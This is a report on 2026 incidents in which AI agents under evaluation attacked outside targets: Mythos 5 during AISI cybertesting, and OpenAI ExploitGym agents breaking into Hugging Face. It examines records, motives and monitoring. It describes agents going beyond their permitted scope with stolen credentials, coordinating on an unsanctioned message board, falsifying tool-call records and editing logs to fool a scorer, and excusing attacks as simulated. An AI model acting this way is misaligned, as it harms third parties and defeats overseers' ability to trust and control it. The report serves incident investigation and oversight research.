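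- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the permitted scope.
- The internet was open, and no monitoring system was watching the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to avoid deceiving people.

The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

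Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected (21%). For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The nine affected runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the behaviour starts by itself than nine isolated runs would be.

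The agent's attempt to cover its tracks could mean that it knew it was doing wrong, or that it was playing a part in a simulation and trying to fool a simulated maintainer. AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in simulated copies of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

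Anthropic's separate re-runs of the original transcript suggest the same conclusion. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack from a given point in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that adding an explicit warning about real people to the model's notes beforehand reduced the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of re-runs, and in 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real.

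In Anthropic's tests, Claude's claim that everything was simulated could be traced to a false statement in the prompt. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, yet Mythos 5 used the same justification. This makes it more likely that the justification came from the model rather than from a single misleading prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

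### Records beyond the transcript

Neither investigation could have reached its findings from the agents' reasoning and actions alone. The other records answer different questions:

| Record | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | What the agent had permission to do, and what it had reason to believe | Anthropic's prompts denied internet access but set no limits on where to look |
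| The configuration of the test | Whether the surroundings matched the prompt and the controls worked | The connection was on, and Opus 4.6's command to quit failed |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent reached, independently of its own account | An alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, exposed the UK incident |
| The exact version of the model | How often the behaviour recurs, and what changes it | The research model's decision to stop turned out to be rare |

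Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the organisations that use agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give investigators access to the system on request. Access to the model matters most when investigators want to know what it believed, because they can't put new questions to a transcript. Companies would also have to preserve old versions, including early, unreleased ones such as the January version of Opus 4.6.

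Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. None of the three articles requires a company to keep a version of a model so that someone can re-run it. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

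These duties would probably not have covered the tests at Anthropic or AISI, since the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The six-month minimum would also have been too short for the fourth incident, a January run that Anthropic found in August, more than six months later.

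## Altered transcripts in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Investigators of the Claude break-ins had to decide how far to trust what a model wrote about its own beliefs. After an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, investigators also had to ask whether the transcripts recorded the agents' actions accurately, because some agents had falsified theirs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

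### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

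Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks searched their surroundings for another way to pass, and found that they could leave notes for each other in a shared software repository, which they then used as a message board.

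Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack was about how to deceive the scorer the agents expected.

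| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. OpenAI staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic brings down the repository. OpenAI replaces it with an empty one |
| 8 July | Agents in new ExploitGym runs set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posts them |
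| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links its agents to the intrusion |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Matching records linked the two companies' investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same outside account. The two companies had collected these records separately, and an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave all three matches.

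### Four sets of records

| Record | Contents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 9 to 13 July | The agents' reasoning, and any action the company could not recover |
| OpenAI's internal data | Alerts, server records, and training and test runs | Direct access for outsiders, who had to ask for what they wanted |
| The message board | 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
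| Transcripts | About 1,300 runs with the full chain of thought | Exact times, and stretches that the system erased |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system four days before OpenAI made the connection. A fuller timeline, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed, followed in late July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs in an online code sandbox the attackers had used. The passages quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) refer to "the agent", in the singular. A log of actions can record 17,600 attempts without showing how many agents made them. The estimate of 700 agents came from the transcripts and the message board.

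Wijk and colleagues write that an agent quickly found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14. Both accounts could be right if the agent tested two before the rest.

### Stolen answers or a look at the scorer

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat. It believed they had guessed that the company might host the benchmark's solutions and had broken in to steal them. The inference was reasonable because the agents searched for private benchmark data, and OpenAI lists two private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark, among the things they took.

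The agents' reasoning suggests a somewhat different aim. Wijk and colleagues had a language model list the motives expressed by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
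| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

An agent might look for transcripts of earlier test runs either to learn how the scorer worked or to find answers. If a download is about equally likely under both motives, it doesn't help distinguish between them, and neither do 17,600 actions of that kind.

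The 60% to 30% split is uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and, they say, the two motives were often hard to tell apart. What the agents knew is better evidence for the investigators' conclusion than the percentages are. Before the attack began, agents could already calculate their flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had little use for a stolen answer, but information about the scorer might have shown them how to make a calculated flag look earned.

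OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning, yet its report gives the same motive as Hugging Face and says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The report gives no count of motives, so it is unclear whether OpenAI weighed the evidence differently or used "solutions" loosely. In all three accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and were not attacking Hugging Face for its own sake.

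Some agents had other reasons. For one coordinator, which sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, the reason was that Hugging Face's servers might run the test's target programs, which agents could then have swapped for easier ones. It seemed to stop pursuing the attack when other agents found no connection, as one would expect if this was its motive. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

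Hugging Face also inferred from the actions that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", in the words of Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account (Fortune, 2026). Every destructive cloud command the agent sent used a setting that simulates the command instead of running it. The setting is good evidence that those commands did no damage, but weaker evidence of restraint, because an intruder that was testing its permissions and didn't want to lose its access would use the same setting.

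The reasoning supports Carreira in at least one case. An agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it left them alone because of what it called huge ethical risks. It still kept using its stolen credentials. Agents were not always this cautious. OpenAI reports that they started new workloads on Hugging Face's clusters and modified a private code repository.

### Awareness of the limits

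The instructions told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another conceded that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

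Wijk and colleagues used a language model to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found many such signs, and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. Even if they searched 30 transcripts, the sample was too small to rule out that up to about 10% of the agents believed this.

Some agents also recognised limits and kept to them. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent on the message board, but dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. These cases make it harder to argue that the agents lacked any concept of acting out of bounds. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

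A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one.

This evidence fits knowing disregard better than the evidence from the Claude incidents did. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but seemed to assume it had permission, and Mythos 5 persuaded itself that everything around it was simulated. The OpenAI agents wrote that they had no permission and gave reasons for going ahead.

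Orders from other agents make intent harder to judge. A quarter of the 100 agents in the motive count had an assignment, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. The agents may therefore have treated messages on the board as instructions. That would help explain why they joined so quickly, but the attack still wasn't commanded, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered it or authorised an agent to order it.

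### How complete the transcripts were

Any count of agents or motives depends on which transcripts the investigators saw. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A set chosen this way comes mostly from intruders, so it can't show how many agents stayed out. It also omits intruders whose transcripts contained none of the search terms.

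The investigators used the message board to measure what was missing. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated this with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the share of activity in the set at roughly 30%.

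OpenAI had earlier said that collecting a complete set of transcripts would take substantial extra time. After this result, it used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had been in contact with the message board between 7 and 13 July. Together with the first set, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not attribute the last one.

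From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The sample is consistent with both figures, but also with a range of others. With one author missing out of 100, the true share of missing authors could be as high as about 5%, and the share of messages with a traceable action could be between about 86% and 97%.

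The gap between the two estimates comes from transcripts with missing pieces. Some end early. Others lost their latest part when the agent's computer reset to an earlier state, which also removed the latest part of the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentions finding messages from itself that it did not remember sending. A separate calculation put the loss from resets at 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted part of the method, so readers can't check the figure.

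Tracing messages misses agents that never posted. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and other parts of the repository. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Actions recorded by Hugging Face could have provided a second sample. Tracing 100 of those actions to the agents that took them would also have caught attackers that never posted.

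The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after agents obtained administrator rights over the replacement repository, which may have let them change or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to do this, but they had no transcripts from the last week.

Names on the board were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name, and at least one accidentally posted under another's. Matching a message to the action that wrote it avoids this problem, and the investigators concluded from such matches that a name usually belonged to one agent.

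### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps.

If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140, the method would place step 110 at 10:05. But if step 105 had been a 15-minute wait, step 110 would have happened at about 10:16. Errors like this grow where known times are far apart.

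The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These tests were easier than estimating times that were actually missing, because known times tend to come in groups. OpenAI therefore looked up 20 exact times to compare with the investigators' figures. The ten times the investigators had read directly from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

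That is good enough to establish the course of the attack. The investigators put the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first code running on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI's timeline has 09:41 and 16:07. The two sets of times are only partly independent, because the investigators took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

The method is too coarse to show which of two agents acted first if they acted minutes apart. Three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that announced the discovery to the board did so, but Wijk and colleagues can't rule out an error in the times.

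### Falsified tool calls

Agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. At least 20% of the agents in the set clearly expressed interest in this, or about 50% under a looser definition. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the scorer, not a person.

Some agents succeeded in altering transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose recorded command or result is false. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed one word, but the recorded result is a different word. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. They found no agent that had used the method to hide part of the attack or fake a success.

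In these transcripts, the link between a tool call and its result could be broken. A hash chain would not have helped, since the entries were already false when the system stored them. How much this matters depends on the finding:

| Finding | Main evidence | Effect of falsified tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Records from both companies | Very little, because the records match |
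| About 700 agents took part | Transcripts, which a language model labelled | Small if falsification was rare. An agent that hid its part would lower the count |
| Agents knew they were out of bounds | Chain of thought | None directly, because the method changed tool calls and left the reasoning alone |
| A particular agent ran a particular command | Often that agent's transcript alone | Could be wrong for any action after the agent had prepared the falsification |

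The reasoning in these transcripts was therefore more trustworthy than the recorded actions, although investigators usually trust an agent's actions more than its explanations. Agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and a search found no attempts to do so. One agent seems to have assumed that nobody logged its thoughts. The preparation for a falsified call also had to appear in the transcript, so a reader who noticed it would know to distrust what followed.

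#### Why subtler changes could remain

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the language model that searched for falsified calls missed some that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A crude test was also easier to detect than a careful deception, so the cases found are probably not typical of any that remain undetected.

Suppose, for illustration, that the search had a 10% chance of noticing each subtle falsification. It would miss all of them only 0.5% of the time if the transcripts contained 50, but 12% of the time if they contained 20. Finding none is therefore decent evidence against widespread subtle falsification, but it can't rule out a handful.

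Wijk and colleagues give another reason to doubt that agents falsified transcripts without leaving a trace. This would be a large step up from a crude test, so they would expect to see intermediate attempts, but they saw none. They also saw no message announcing such a success, though they didn't search thoroughly. The argument is fairly strong for these agents because they shared their discoveries freely, but it is weaker if the intermediate attempts were themselves hard to see.

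Some agents aimed to delete the part of their transcripts where they had first seen a calculated flag. They edited logs they could reach on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Others aimed to trigger a reset that would have wiped recent entries. The investigators found no successful alterations up to 13 July, but they can't rule out later ones because agents went deeper into OpenAI's systems between then and 19 July.

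OpenAI's report seems to contradict the finding. In it, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, say that false results appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate log, but the report doesn't describe one. A record of the commands each machine actually ran, stored where the agents could not reach it, would show which calls were false.

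### Terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The period covers the whole attack on Hugging Face, since both companies date its end to 13 July. It leaves out the agents' first use of improvised message boards, in May, and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also omit three from METR's general proposal for such investigations, including how the behaviour arose in training.

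OpenAI's analysis is the only public evidence on whether training encouraged the behaviour. The company found that agents cheated and probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training progressed, in runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where it was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. These findings support the view that training encouraged the behaviour, and the admission is against OpenAI's interest. But OpenAI selected the examples, and outsiders haven't tested the trend.

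OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had over 100, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that they considered future cooperation with AI companies when negotiating wording and redactions, but say they stand by their substantive claims.

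A search for deception in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators found them only later, on their third visit, which OpenAI had offered so that they could study a fuller set of transcripts.

#### No access to the research model

Nobody could re-run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the best test of motive, which was to restart an agent just before it joined the attack, tell it exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

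The findings on motive are therefore at the same stage as Anthropic's were in July, before re-runs changed its account of the Claude incidents. They may be more reliable, because the OpenAI agents' statements about scope were admissions, whereas Claude's claim that its surroundings were simulated served as an excuse. A model has less obvious reason to invent an admission than an excuse, although its reasoning may still leave out what drove its behaviour.

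In one related experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested.

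#### Analysis by a participant

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, it suggested that the first might have overstated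 the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. A Claude monitor had made a similar error when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

GPT-5.6 Sol could also have misled the investigators deliberately. They noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without the model, and that they checked what they could by hand. One of these checks used the exact times from OpenAI. Repeating the searches with another company's model would have exposed errors specific to GPT-5.6 Sol.

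The bias probably makes the reader too charitable to the agents. It would then understate their awareness of wrongdoing, so the finding that they knew they were out of bounds is fairly secure. It would also make deception look rarer than it was, so the finding that agents seldom tried to hide from people is less secure, especially as the investigators found misleading descriptions on submissions to Hugging Face.

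OpenAI now proposes to use models for this work while agents are running. It says its current monitor, which reads the chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The 27 June alert reached staff almost two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue.
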